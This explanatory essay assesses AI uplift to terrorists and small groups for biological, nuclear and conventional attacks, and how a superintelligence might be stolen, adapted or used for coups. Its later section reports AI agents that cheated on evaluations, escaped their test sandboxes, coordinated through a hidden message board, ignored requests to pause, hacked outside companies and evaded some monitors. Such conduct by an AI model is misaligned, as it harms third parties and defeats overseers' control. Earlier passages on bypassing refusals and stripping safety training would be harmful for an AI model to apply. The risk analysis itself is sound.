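The models in both studies were more than a year old by December 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. They point out that newer systems designed for biology make fewer of the kinds of mistakes that held their participants back.

In Sandberg and Nelson's chain model, help with the hardest step shifts far more danger to weak actors than help with ordinary steps. The mid-2025 models helped with a fairly easy step but failed at harder ones. If later models can do the harder steps, uplift could rise suddenly, even though each new model is only somewhat better than the last.

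Anthropic's assessments have become less reassuring. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic added what it described as precautionary protections against helping people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Zhang and colleagues, beginners in the company's internal trials had done notably better with AI on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, although such trials typically involved only eight to ten people.

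Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that Opus 4 and another 2025 model were well short of being able to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. Anthropic can no longer give that assurance about its current models, so it released Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a much wider range of biology questions. The company had come to worry about experts doing new research as well as beginners copying known weapons.

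Once a model does very well on written tests, those tests can no longer show whether it would help a weapon-maker a little or a lot, so a high score can't rule out danger, but it doesn't establish it either. In the laboratory trial, models that outperformed experts on paper gave beginners only modest help in practice, which is a good reason to be careful about inferring danger from test scores. But the trial's upper limit of 2.6-fold uplift applies to beginners using chatbots from mid-2025, and it is not a limit on how much newer models could help experts.

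### What Anthropic found among its users

The September report also describes misuse that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Five cases involved biology. The users in those cases were working scientists, and most had links to state institutions or state research programmes, so they weren't small actors in the sense used here.

In one case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a service that resold access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its products. The service's developers later arranged for other companies' more permissive models to receive the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within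 days.

The amount of help varied widely. A researcher planning influenza experiments exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters blocked this work on stronger models, so the researcher had to use Anthropic's weakest ones. Anthropic judged their help to be limited and mostly clerical. Another user had the much stronger Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design.

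The last two cases involved research on toxins that could lead to either medicines or weapons. Claude's filters mostly let this work through, because Anthropic had designed them to stop beginners from making known catastrophic weapons. One researcher asked Claude to describe the substances vaguely in official progress reports.

Anthropic doesn't accuse any of the five of intending harm. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (Volz, New York Times) reports that the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate, because the same work can lead to a vaccine or a dangerous pathogen. Even the scientists might not know whether their research is legitimate. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a secret Soviet weapons programme in which most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

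Anthropic also argues that skilled plotters will hide their purpose, so anyone who openly admits to wanting a weapon is probably not very capable. That may be true, but it makes the cases hard to interpret, because if a plot looks just like ordinary research, finding ordinary research is almost no evidence of how many plots there are. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them normal civilian science. It doesn't regard its cases as evidence that a biological attack with Claude's help is imminent.

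None of the five cases shows a small group trying to build a biological weapon. This is only mildly reassuring, because Anthropic published a selection of the cases it had caught among its own users. No AI company would be able to see what a group did with an open-weight model on its own computers.

Two of the report's six conventional weapons cases involve groups closer to the small actors considered here. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, one doing research and one checking the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but not all. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic also found a small freelance team in Russia developing software for a swarm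 of attack drones that could choose their own targets.

Both groups used AI in place of colleagues they would otherwise have had to recruit. For a group like Aum Shinrikyo, that might be more valuable than better textbooks. Both groups already had relevant expertise and equipment, so their cases don't show that AI can turn beginners into weapon-makers.

### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed evidence about terrorists comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram and published her findings in July 2026. The interviewees came from both of the group's main factions, one of which is Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP).

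HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* cites accounts that militant factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Commanders asked the chatbots for help identifying captured weapons, improving explosives, planning attacks and working out afterwards what had gone wrong.

This use of AI was organized. Former ISWAP members described training sessions that foreign jihadists held between 2023 and 2025, including one for about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The trainers taught people how to get around the AI tools' refusals. Both factions set up AI units, which managed accounts and paid subscriptions, and passed advice to commanders. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves.

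The organisation therefore needed only a few skilled users for many people to benefit. Active Site's beginners had to work alone, without a coach or colleague who was good with AI, so their results may understate what an organised group could do with the same models.

The former members thought AI had made a real difference. One said the group's bombs had become more powerful, and another described learning to send 20 fighters on some attacks instead of 200. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that ISWAP used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that its fighters could cross defensive trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. They then captured the base, according to Ingram, a former US State Department counterterrorism official.

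The motorcycle story shows how much practice people may still need after an AI has advised them. A small cell working in secret probably couldn't lose 18 people in training and carry on, as an insurgent army can.

Ingram points out that all of this comes from testimony, not server logs. Juelich doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. The foreign trainers who brought the laptops also came from networks that had long passed on weapons skills and battlefield tactics, so some of the improvement that former members credited to AI may have come from the trainers themselves.

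In December, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) presented Boko Haram as just the start of a wider problem. All the uses of AI that Juelich documented were conventional, although some former members said the group had considered weapons that could cause mass casualties. Her interviews show that an organisation with many willing killers now treats AI as a normal tool, but not that it has come any closer to a biological weapon.

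### Mass destruction or better bombs

Juelich also co-wrote *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October 2026. It examines which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may happen. The predictions are falsifiable, whereas most forecasts in this field are probabilities that no single event can prove wrong. Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, summarizes the paper's message to AI companies as a warning that they must act now.

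In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that AI companies are concentrating on the wrong weapons. He thinks AI is much more likely to help terrorists with guns and explosives, which already kill thousands of people a year. He notes that the Boston Marathon bombing killed five people and the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168, and attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, which AI can improve. Police described the January 2025 bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device.

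Other terrorism researchers also expect gradual change. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" and expects propaganda and recruitment to be among the most important uses. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many feared uses of AI are still hypothetical.

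That preference doesn't necessarily make AI less dangerous, because a chatbot is cheap and easy to adapt even if the weapons people worry about are not. The same article traces modern terrorism partly to the invention of dynamite, which suggests that a convenient new tool can change terrorism a great deal.

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, tested 27 leading models on about 2,500 requests based on real cases. According to Ingram, about a third of the responses contained useful help beyond what a search engine would provide. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about acquiring firearms. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported in October 2026 that three in five models had failed the organisation's safety test. The test measures what models will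 write, not how much better a person would do after reading it.

The same organisation has counted more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism or mass violence. These cases are linked to more than 70 deaths, or a little over two per case. The record so far supports Brobst's view of which attacks AI is most likely to assist.

Brobst's view of priorities doesn't follow as easily, because even if he is right about what terrorists will usually do with AI, preventing the rare biological attack could save more lives. Suppose terrorists kill 5,000 people a year with conventional weapons and AI raises that by 10%, or 500 deaths. AI would cause the same number of expected deaths if it raised the yearly chance of a biological attack that killed a million people by one in 2,000. None of the trials, misuse reports or interviews could detect or rule out a change that small.

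### Why AI adds less to nuclear danger

Better advice is less useful to a small group that wants a nuclear weapon. Capable people could already work out a design themselves, as the Livermore experiment showed, and no adviser can supply the fissile material.

AI also has less room to improve the building of a bomb than to improve biology work. Bunn guessed that the chance of turning material into a working bomb was 40%, so even perfect advice could raise it only 2.5-fold. About one in 15 of Active Site's beginners completed the core biology tasks without AI, which leaves room for a much larger improvement. The two figures describe very different people, but they illustrate why AI can contribute more when people lack skill than when they lack material.

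AI might add more to nuclear risk by helping a group obtain material. In another of Anthropic's cases, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find intermediaries in other countries and write enquiries that hid the real buyer, so that European goods could reach Russia despite export controls. The scheme was difficult to detect because each request looked like ordinary office work.

Unlike those goods, however, fissile material rarely has willing commercial sellers. If AI still raised a group's chance of getting what it sought from 20% to 30%, the yearly risk of a nuclear attack in Bunn's model would rise from 3.4% to about 5.1%.

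The Belfer Center's paper leaves nuclear attacks out of its predictions, and none of the cases in Anthropic's report involves a nuclear weapon. This would fit with AI giving small groups little help with nuclear weapons, but companies and researchers may also have looked harder for biological misuse. A government that already has fissile material and engineers could use AI to speed up almost every part of its weapons work, so it probably has more to gain from AI than a small group with neither.

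## What it takes to build or seize a superintelligence for harm

A small group that wants a biological weapon mostly lacks skill, and one that wants a nuclear weapon lacks fissile material. A small group that wanted to build a superintelligence would lack almost everything, since even the richest AI companies haven't built one yet. But a malicious developer might be able to start from an existing AI, by stealing a company's model, redirecting an organisation's own AI to seize power, or downloading a published model and altering it.

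### Why some consider malice the worst case

Yampolskiy classifies the ways AI systems become dangerous by cause and by whether the danger arises before or after deployment. He uses this classification to rank deliberately malevolent AI above accidents.

| Cause | Before the AI is in use | After the AI is in use |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Its makers design it to do harm, or a saboteur alters it | A hacker reverses its goal, so that it tries to cause cancer instead of curing it |
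| By mistake | Engineers give it a goal that doesn't match what they want | It misunderstands a command |
| Surroundings | People obtain a complete AI from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | A cosmic ray changes part of its memory |
| The AI itself | It develops aims of its own while improving itself | It behaves well for years, then takes over when it can |

He argues that a malicious designer can deliberately combine every known flaw, whereas an accident involves only the mistakes engineers happen to make. He also thinks such an AI would be the hardest kind to defend against. Once AI is widespread, he sees little that anyone could do about deliberate misuse, except perhaps to rely on an early, benevolent superintelligence to stop later malevolent ones, and he expects that this would probably fail.

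The argument supports the claim that the worst malicious AI would be at least as dangerous as the worst accidental one. It doesn't show that malice adds more to the total risk, which also depends on how often each occurs. Well-meaning developers can make mistakes, and there are many more of them than malicious ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten companies each build a superintelligence. Each has a 1% chance of losing control of it, and a 1% chance of having a leader who would use it to try to conquer the world. If half of those attempts would succeed, the expected number of accidents is 0.1 and the expected number of conquests is 0.05.

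*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists eleven kinds of people and organisations that might create a malevolent AI on purpose. They include militaries, governments, corporations, doomsday cults, psychopaths and depressed people who want to die. Others are people who think AI is harmless and set out to prove it, and unethical safety researchers who want to keep their funding.

The paper borrows its approach from computer security, where researchers publish weaknesses so that others can fix them. It leaves out details that would help an attacker and concentrates on how a lack of expert oversight and secret code would favour a malicious project. Pistono and Yampolskiy recognise that publishing the code is an imperfect remedy. More people could find and fix problems, but people who could never have built an AI themselves could turn a safe one into a dangerous one.

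The list covers motives but includes very little about means. It has both a depressed person and an army on it, though of the two only the army could pay for a large AI project. So we can infer almost nothing from the length of the list about how many malicious developers to expect.

### Whether obedient AI helps the wrong people

Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design* (*Philosophy & Technology*), argues that making AI easier to align also makes malevolent AI easier to create. Language agents are AI systems built around a language model that store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini had proposed that these agents would be easier to align, because people can state a goal in plain words and read the AI's reasoning. Yum agrees but replies that a terrorist could also state a goal in plain words.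 Even a false belief that alignment had become easy might encourage malicious people to try to create malevolent AI.

He also claims, more speculatively, that language agents will probably do more harm than good. His reasons are that some harms, such as extinction, are irreversible, that criminals, unlike hospitals, don't wait for regulatory approval, and that causing harm is generally easier than sustaining a benefit. He doubts that companies could solve the problem by restricting access to responsible users, because hackers steal software and dangerous people can pretend to be responsible. He is almost as doubtful about training models to refuse harmful requests, since users keep finding ways around the refusals.

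In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, a direct reply to Yum, Kirk-Giannini agrees that malicious use is a serious risk but objects to how Yum weighs it. The right comparison is between a world with the alignment method and the same world without it, and many of the harms Yum lists, such as mass surveillance, would be possible in both. Yum also omits the method's main benefit, which is a lower chance that a misaligned AI causes a catastrophe. Yum argues that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, but his examples include software that mistranslates a name. As Kirk-Giannini points out, people who fear a misalignment catastrophe worry about far more capable systems.

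Kirk-Giannini is right about the comparison, but it doesn't settle whether reducing one risk while increasing the other would raise or lower the total. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% from misalignment and 2% from malicious use. A method that halved the first and doubled the second would lower the total from 12% to 9%. If the chances were instead 4% and 6%, the same method would raise the total from 10% to 14%. Nobody knows the real numbers well enough to say which case is closer to the truth.

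The alignment problem is also an obstacle for malicious developers. *Misalignment or misuse?* observes that an operator can't use an AI to carry out a long plan, such as setting up a dictatorship, unless the AI reliably follows orders. Sharing the operator's goals at the start would not be enough, because the operator's goals might change while the AI's stayed the same. Someone who wanted human extinction could be less careful, because an AI that escaped their control and killed everyone for reasons of its own would still achieve what they wanted.

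Yum's argument is weaker for a different reason when applied to building an AI from scratch. Easier alignment would remove one obstacle, but a small group still could not afford the computers.

### Building one from nothing

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. Some of this spending goes to running models for customers, so the total overstates the cost of training a single model. But a company without customers would have to fund its training another way.

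In 2016, Pistono and Yampolskiy welcomed the founding of OpenAI, then a non-profit with more than $1 billion in pledges. Anthropic now spends that much on computing about every nine days. At that rate, Aum Shinrikyo's entire fortune would have lasted less than ten days. Sotos counted about two dozen people and families who could pay for a $50 billion project. That sum would cover Anthropic's current computing spending for about 15 months.

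Chips are unevenly distributed as well as expensive. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That leaves about 18% for everyone else, including some rich and technically advanced countries. The capacity added each quarter is also growing about 2.5-fold a year, so anyone who bought a large stock of chips today and then stopped buying would see their share shrink quickly.

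A malicious developer would need talented researchers as well as money and chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training a large model is a difficult engineering task that requires such people. They are scarce, and most would presumably refuse to work for a cult. A malicious founder could try to hide the purpose from them, as the Soviet Union did with the scientists at Biopreparat, but would have to do so without a state's laboratories and secret police.

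Only a handful of companies, mainly in the United States and China, currently train models at or near the frontier. Nobody knows what a superintelligence would cost to build, and a discovery might make one much cheaper than today's spending suggests. But the companies that already have the most researchers and computers would be the most likely to make that discovery and the quickest to use it.

### Taking control of someone else's

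Stealing a model avoids nearly all of these costs. *Misalignment or misuse?* points out that anyone who steals a model's weights, the trained parameters that determine how it behaves, is in much the same position as its designers. A small amount of further training is enough to undo the safety training of current models. The National Security Agency, the CIA, Google and Microsoft have all suffered severe security breaches despite investing heavily in security.

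A thief would still need enough hardware to run a stolen superintelligence. The original owners would keep improving their own copy, so the stolen one would become increasingly outdated unless the thief could improve it too.

An insider could make theft easier or sabotage the AI without stealing it. Yampolskiy mentions that programmers, testers and even janitors might have the necessary access. Some insiders might be foreign agents, and others might adopt extreme beliefs after being hired. A well-meaning employee could also leak a model, for instance out of fear that the company was becoming too powerful, and some of the people who downloaded it might intend harm.

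Leaders of a company or government could use AI they already control to seize power, without having to steal it. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research organisation Forethought, examines how they could do this. People who seize power have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep working, and the soldiers and officials can refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI could do many of their jobs, so a leader would need fewer human supporters.

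The report describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could openly insist on AI systems that are loyal to them rather than to the law. A company's executives could make its AI secretly loyal to them, and that loyalty would remain when the government or the army started using it. Or a few people could keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves and use them to plan and carry out a coup.

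Taking over one country might not require a superintelligence. An AI that could run an army's drones and a ministry's paperwork might be enough, even if it were far from outdoing humans at everything. Taking over the world would be much harder, because other countries would have AI systems of their own.

Such a coup faces two obstacles: the engineers who train an AI to have a secret loyalty might report it, and the armed forces could shut down the company's data centres if they found out in time. But these obstacles weaken as AI does more of the work, because fewer employees can then notice that something is wrong. Nobody has yet taken over a country this way, so the argument is untested in practice.

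The danger doesn't depend on an unusually bad leader, although Althaus and Baumann's concern about malevolent people reaching high office is relevant. *Misalignment or misuse?* suggests that no human could be trusted with sole control of an AI able to dominate humanity. Many people might use it to take power if they were sure it was safe, and some would believe they were doing good.

### Adapting an open-weight model

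Malicious actors can get an open-weight model without stealing it or recruiting an insider, because its makers have published the weights. The danger depends partly on how far such models are behind the best closed ones, whose weights companies keep private.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. It compares an open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

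Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. Its lag grew by 29 days over the next 29 days because the model itself did not change. Raschka compares only models that the public can use, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the gap between open-weight models and the strongest models in existence is probably larger.

Other measurements give similar results. The research organisation Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. They seem to be somewhat further behind at hacking. In October, the best of them was six to seven months behind closed models, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier tested slightly older models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier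 are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

None of these models is a superintelligence. Retraining one can remove its refusals or give it new goals but doesn't make it much more intelligent, so a terrorist using Kimi is still a small actor with an ordinary AI.

The lag would matter far more if a company built a superintelligence and open-weight models continued to follow just as closely. Anyone with enough hardware could then run one within about three to seven months. Open-weight models are close to the frontier because wealthy companies, such as Amazon, choose to train them and give them away. If those companies or their governments decided that a model was too dangerous to publish, a small group would fall much further behind the leaders. But they would have to decide before publishing the weights, since nobody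 can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### How capability spreads

Even if nobody stole or published a superintelligence, building one would become cheaper over time. Pilz and colleagues explain that spending on computing and the price of hardware determine how many calculations a developer can afford, while the efficiency of the algorithms determines how good a model those calculations produce. When hardware gets cheaper or algorithms improve, the same money buys a better model.

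"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" describes two effects of using compute more efficiently. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so developers who were already ahead can go further. Small actors therefore keep gaining abilities that only the leaders used to have, while the leaders keep gaining new ones.

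The cost of training an AI model can fall very fast. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a drop of nearly fourfold a year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a drop of a little over threefold a year.

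Suppose that the first superintelligence costs $1 billion to train and that the cost falls threefold a year. It would be $333 million after one year and $111 million after two. The time until it reached $1 million, a thousandth of the original cost, would be:

ln(1,000) / ln(3) = 6.3 years

A group willing to spend $30 million, which Aum Shinrikyo is estimated to have spent on making sarin, would have to wait only 3.2 years. After 6.3 years, though, a company that kept spending $1 billion could train a model that would have cost $1 trillion at the start.

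These times depend heavily on how fast the cost falls. If it halved each year, a million-dollar version would take ten years. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate it would take 2.7 years, but the cost of training a new model may fall at a different rate from the cost of getting a certain score on a test. The times also depend on the starting price. If the first superintelligence cost $100 billion, a threefold annual fall would bring it within a million-dollar budget after about ten and a half years.

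The leaders have also been moving ahead by spending more. Anthropic's computing budget has been growing fourfold a year. That can't last, because another 6.3 years of it would make the budget about 6,000 times as large, more than the world economy produces in a year. When the growth slows, the leaders will lose one of their advantages over everyone else, though they will still benefit from any algorithms they haven't published.

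### When being late protects the world

A malicious developer who gets a superintelligence several years after everyone else may face defences that are already in place. Pilz and colleagues suggest that companies with the best models could use them to build these defences before weaker models spread. In computer security, for example, a stronger AI could find the flaws in a program, and the program's makers could fix them before anyone attacked.

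Discovering a software flaw before attackers do doesn't protect users until they receive the fix. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox web browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from fixes that the browser's developers had already written but that had not yet reached users.

A lead protects the world only if it lasts longer than it takes to put defences in place. A three-month lead may be long enough to update most of the world's browsers, but it would be far too short to develop a defence that takes a decade, as Sotos thinks a defence against engineered disease might. Pilz and colleagues also warn that biotechnology may greatly favour attackers, in which case even a much better AI might not be able to protect people from a worse one.

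The latecomer's goal also matters. Arriving late is a severe handicap for somebody who wants to rule the world, because they have to overcome everyone else, including governments with newer and stronger AI. Somebody who wants to kill as many people as possible doesn't have to defeat those governments, and may only need an AI good enough to get one attack past them. The performance effect therefore protects well against late conquerors but much less well against late mass killers, who benefit from the access effect alone.

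Both kinds of protection assume that the leading organisations are well-meaning. If the first organisation with a superintelligence wants to seize power, its lead helps it do so, because nobody else has a comparable AI to resist it with.

### Who could do it now

Pistono and Yampolskiy list eleven kinds of malicious developer, but only militaries, governments and corporations could plausibly build a superintelligence in the next few years. The most likely individual culprit is someone who already has authority in one of these organizations. Bioterrorism is very different because the potential attackers are thousands or millions of people with little power.

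A small number of people can still create a large risk. Suppose that five organisations have a superintelligence and that 20 people in each could turn it to their own purposes. To pose the same annual hazard as Sotos's 3,000 biologists, each of these 100 people would need a 30 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe each year, compared with one in a million for each biologist. That doesn't seem far-fetched for ambitious people who would already control most of what they needed, but it is only a guess, and it applies only once a superintelligence exists.

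For now, a small actor could become a malicious developer in this sense only if a larger actor built a superintelligence and then failed to guard it or decided to publish it. Even if the larger actor kept it secure and unpublished, falling costs might bring building a superintelligence within a small group's budget some years later.

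## What a superintelligence would add to the harm people can already do

Anyone who built or stole a superintelligence would still need a way to hurt people with it, and Sotos bases much of his case for putting weapons first on this fact. He calls anything that thinks, whether a person or a machine, a "central system", and anything it uses to act on the world a "peripheral system". Peripheral systems include weapons, laboratories, computer networks and also words, because a pamphlet can help start a revolution.

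### The argument for securing the tools first

Sotos's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An intelligence that can neither communicate nor move anything is harmless.
2. Any harm that an intelligence does must therefore pass through a peripheral system.
3. Peripheral systems able to end civilisation already exist, and people control them.
4. A person with narrow but powerful software can use these systems before a superintelligence can.
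5. So the most urgent job is to make the tools harder to misuse.

One of his examples is Stalin, who was not superintelligent but controlled the Soviet security apparatus, which killed a million people in 1937 and 1938. Had he been in Switzerland, the same intelligence would not have enabled him to kill that many people. An asteroid can destroy a civilisation without having any intelligence.

Sotos also uses a story from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI designs a microbe to wipe out humanity and then recruits or tricks people into getting the supplies and making it. Sotos finds the story consistent but thinks it is the wrong thing to worry about today, because malicious people could use specialised software for the design and their own staff and equipment for the rest, without a superintelligence.

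The best feature of this approach is that it doesn't require knowing who the attacker will be. A precaution that stopped people from making the microbe would also hinder Bostrom's AI. Sotos wants the world to be more like Switzerland than the Soviet Union, so that a superintelligence with Stalin's aims would find them harder to carry out.

### Where the premises are weak

Hardly any real AI is isolated in the sense that would make it harmless. Sotos counts words as a peripheral system, so a chatbot that answers one question is already connected to the world. An AI that never told anyone anything would be useless, so no company would pay to build it.

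Doing harm requires tools, but someone who lacks them can acquire them. Stalin gained control of the security apparatus by spending years taking over the party and the state that ran it. A superintelligence that was better than any human at politics or hacking might also acquire tools that its makers never gave it.

A superintelligence could also invent new weapons. Sotos accepts this, but says that an AI bent on killing everyone wouldn't need them if people had left the old ones unsecured. That is a fair answer today, but it becomes weaker if governments take his advice, because new weapons matter more once the old ones are hard to use.

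*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation. One of its examples is a system that could find every nuclear submarine and mobile missile launcher. Nuclear-armed states avoid attacking each other partly because they expect retaliation. A government that could find and destroy all its rival's weapons at once would have less retaliation to fear, and so less reason not to use the nuclear weapons it already has.

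Sotos argues that narrow software excellent at biotechnology must exist before a superintelligence, because a superintelligence is by definition excellent at nearly everything, including biotechnology. This doesn't follow, because one general system could become excellent at biology and at everything else at about the same time. The existence of such software also doesn't mean that malicious people can get it. He may still be right in practice, since ordinary AI already gives beginners expert-level written answers in biology and nobody has built a superintelligence.

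A more serious problem is that the same tool can be much more dangerous in some hands than in others. Suppose a plot has a 1% chance of success. A human group that fails will often end up in prison, so it gets one try. If an AI could make 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one would succeed is:

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because both the defenders and the AI would learn from early failures. The AI might also be able to run many copies of itself. Nielsen (2025) points out in *ASI existential risk* that anyone who can make one such mind can scale up to a million, each running a thousand times faster.

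An AI could also work against the people trying to stop it. Unlike a disease, it could break into the computers of a laboratory developing a vaccine, send hospitals false instructions in a health minister's name, or search for survivors in hiding. Kallenborn and Ackerman considered it extremely unlikely that terrorists could cause extinction, but an attacker that kept adapting until nobody was left would be a different kind of threat. Sotos's formula doesn't capture this difference because it counts every successful attack as the end of civilisation.

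### When models got out of their tests

Developers deliberately connect AI systems to the world. The cryptographer Matthew Green warns that personal AI agents linked through email and shared documents provide "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A worm is a program that spreads itself between computers. Anthropic has also begun trying out a standard for AI agents that operate physical equipment in research laboratories and factories.

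Isolation has also failed when developers wanted it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents, separate running copies of the models, should have had no internet access and no contact with each other. They found ways to leave messages in a shared system that supplied software packages and to reach the internet through it.

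The first message appeared during training on May 12. In early July the agents' activity crashed the system, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. The agents had a new message board by July 8, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding. They then divided up the work, with some looking for security flaws and others for passwords. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and ran code on dozens of its servers. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

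The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, because they were looking for the answers to their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they kept going for days because they believed the test would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so they gained nothing by continuing.

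The incident led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth case. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it.

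In July Anthropic put most of the blame on the faulty set-up, but by September it had concluded that the models' behaviour was also at fault. Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that the internet it was using was real. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer clues, the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An unreleased model stopped by itself once it identified its target as real, but in most reruns it carried on.

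Other developers had similar incidents. Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during tests in May. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traces Meta's case to a configuration error like Anthropic's. But better configuration would not have prevented every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a British government test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers deliberately gave it access.

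These cases are good evidence against relying on isolation. OpenAI's case is also evidence that many copies of a model can cooperate without permission and start again after a setback. Their cooperation was limited, though, as the agents sometimes got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause.

The cases are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. The developers had given the models hacking tasks and switched off some of their usual safeguards. The models were trying to complete their tests, and none is known to have tried to hurt anyone or gained access to a weapon or a biological laboratory. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had coordinated with other copies of itself or tried to hide what it was doing.

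Some of the evidence supports Sotos. Claude got in through weak passwords and other basic gaps, so ordinary security would have kept it out. But OpenAI's agents also used previously unknown flaws. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its newer Astra model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Securing computers against such models is a continuing contest, and defenders will need AI about as good as the attackers'.

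AI monitors can also make mistakes. Anthropic tested several automated monitors on its incidents. Its new live monitors, which block actions, caught the behaviour reliably, but the filters that block dangerous actions in some of its products would have stopped only two of the three main incidents. Another type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. Mythos 5 doesn't seem to have been trying to deceive the monitor, and an AI that was trying might succeed more often.

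### The time it takes to make things

Many people doubt that any precaution could work against a superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that it might surpass humans as far as humans surpass beetles, and so might foresee every defence. Sotos considers this hopelessness both wrong and dangerous. He points out that snakes kill about 100,000 people a year despite having tiny brains.

His main reply is that production takes time. A machine might become superintelligent in minutes and immediately think of an unbeatable plan, but the plan might require radio transmitters every thousand feet across the world. Somebody would have to make and install them, and people could interfere before that was done. Sotos calls this period a "vulnerability window" and wants to lengthen it by limiting the tools already available to a new superintelligence.

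How much time people would have to respond depends on the plan. Ruling the world by force would probably take huge numbers of drones or robots, along with factories and power stations that are hard to hide. A disease needs far less industry because microbes multiply on their own. Sotos says biology favours the attacker, since microbes can spread widely before anyone has made and distributed a countermeasure. People would therefore probably have the least time to respond to a biological weapon, the kind that worries him most.

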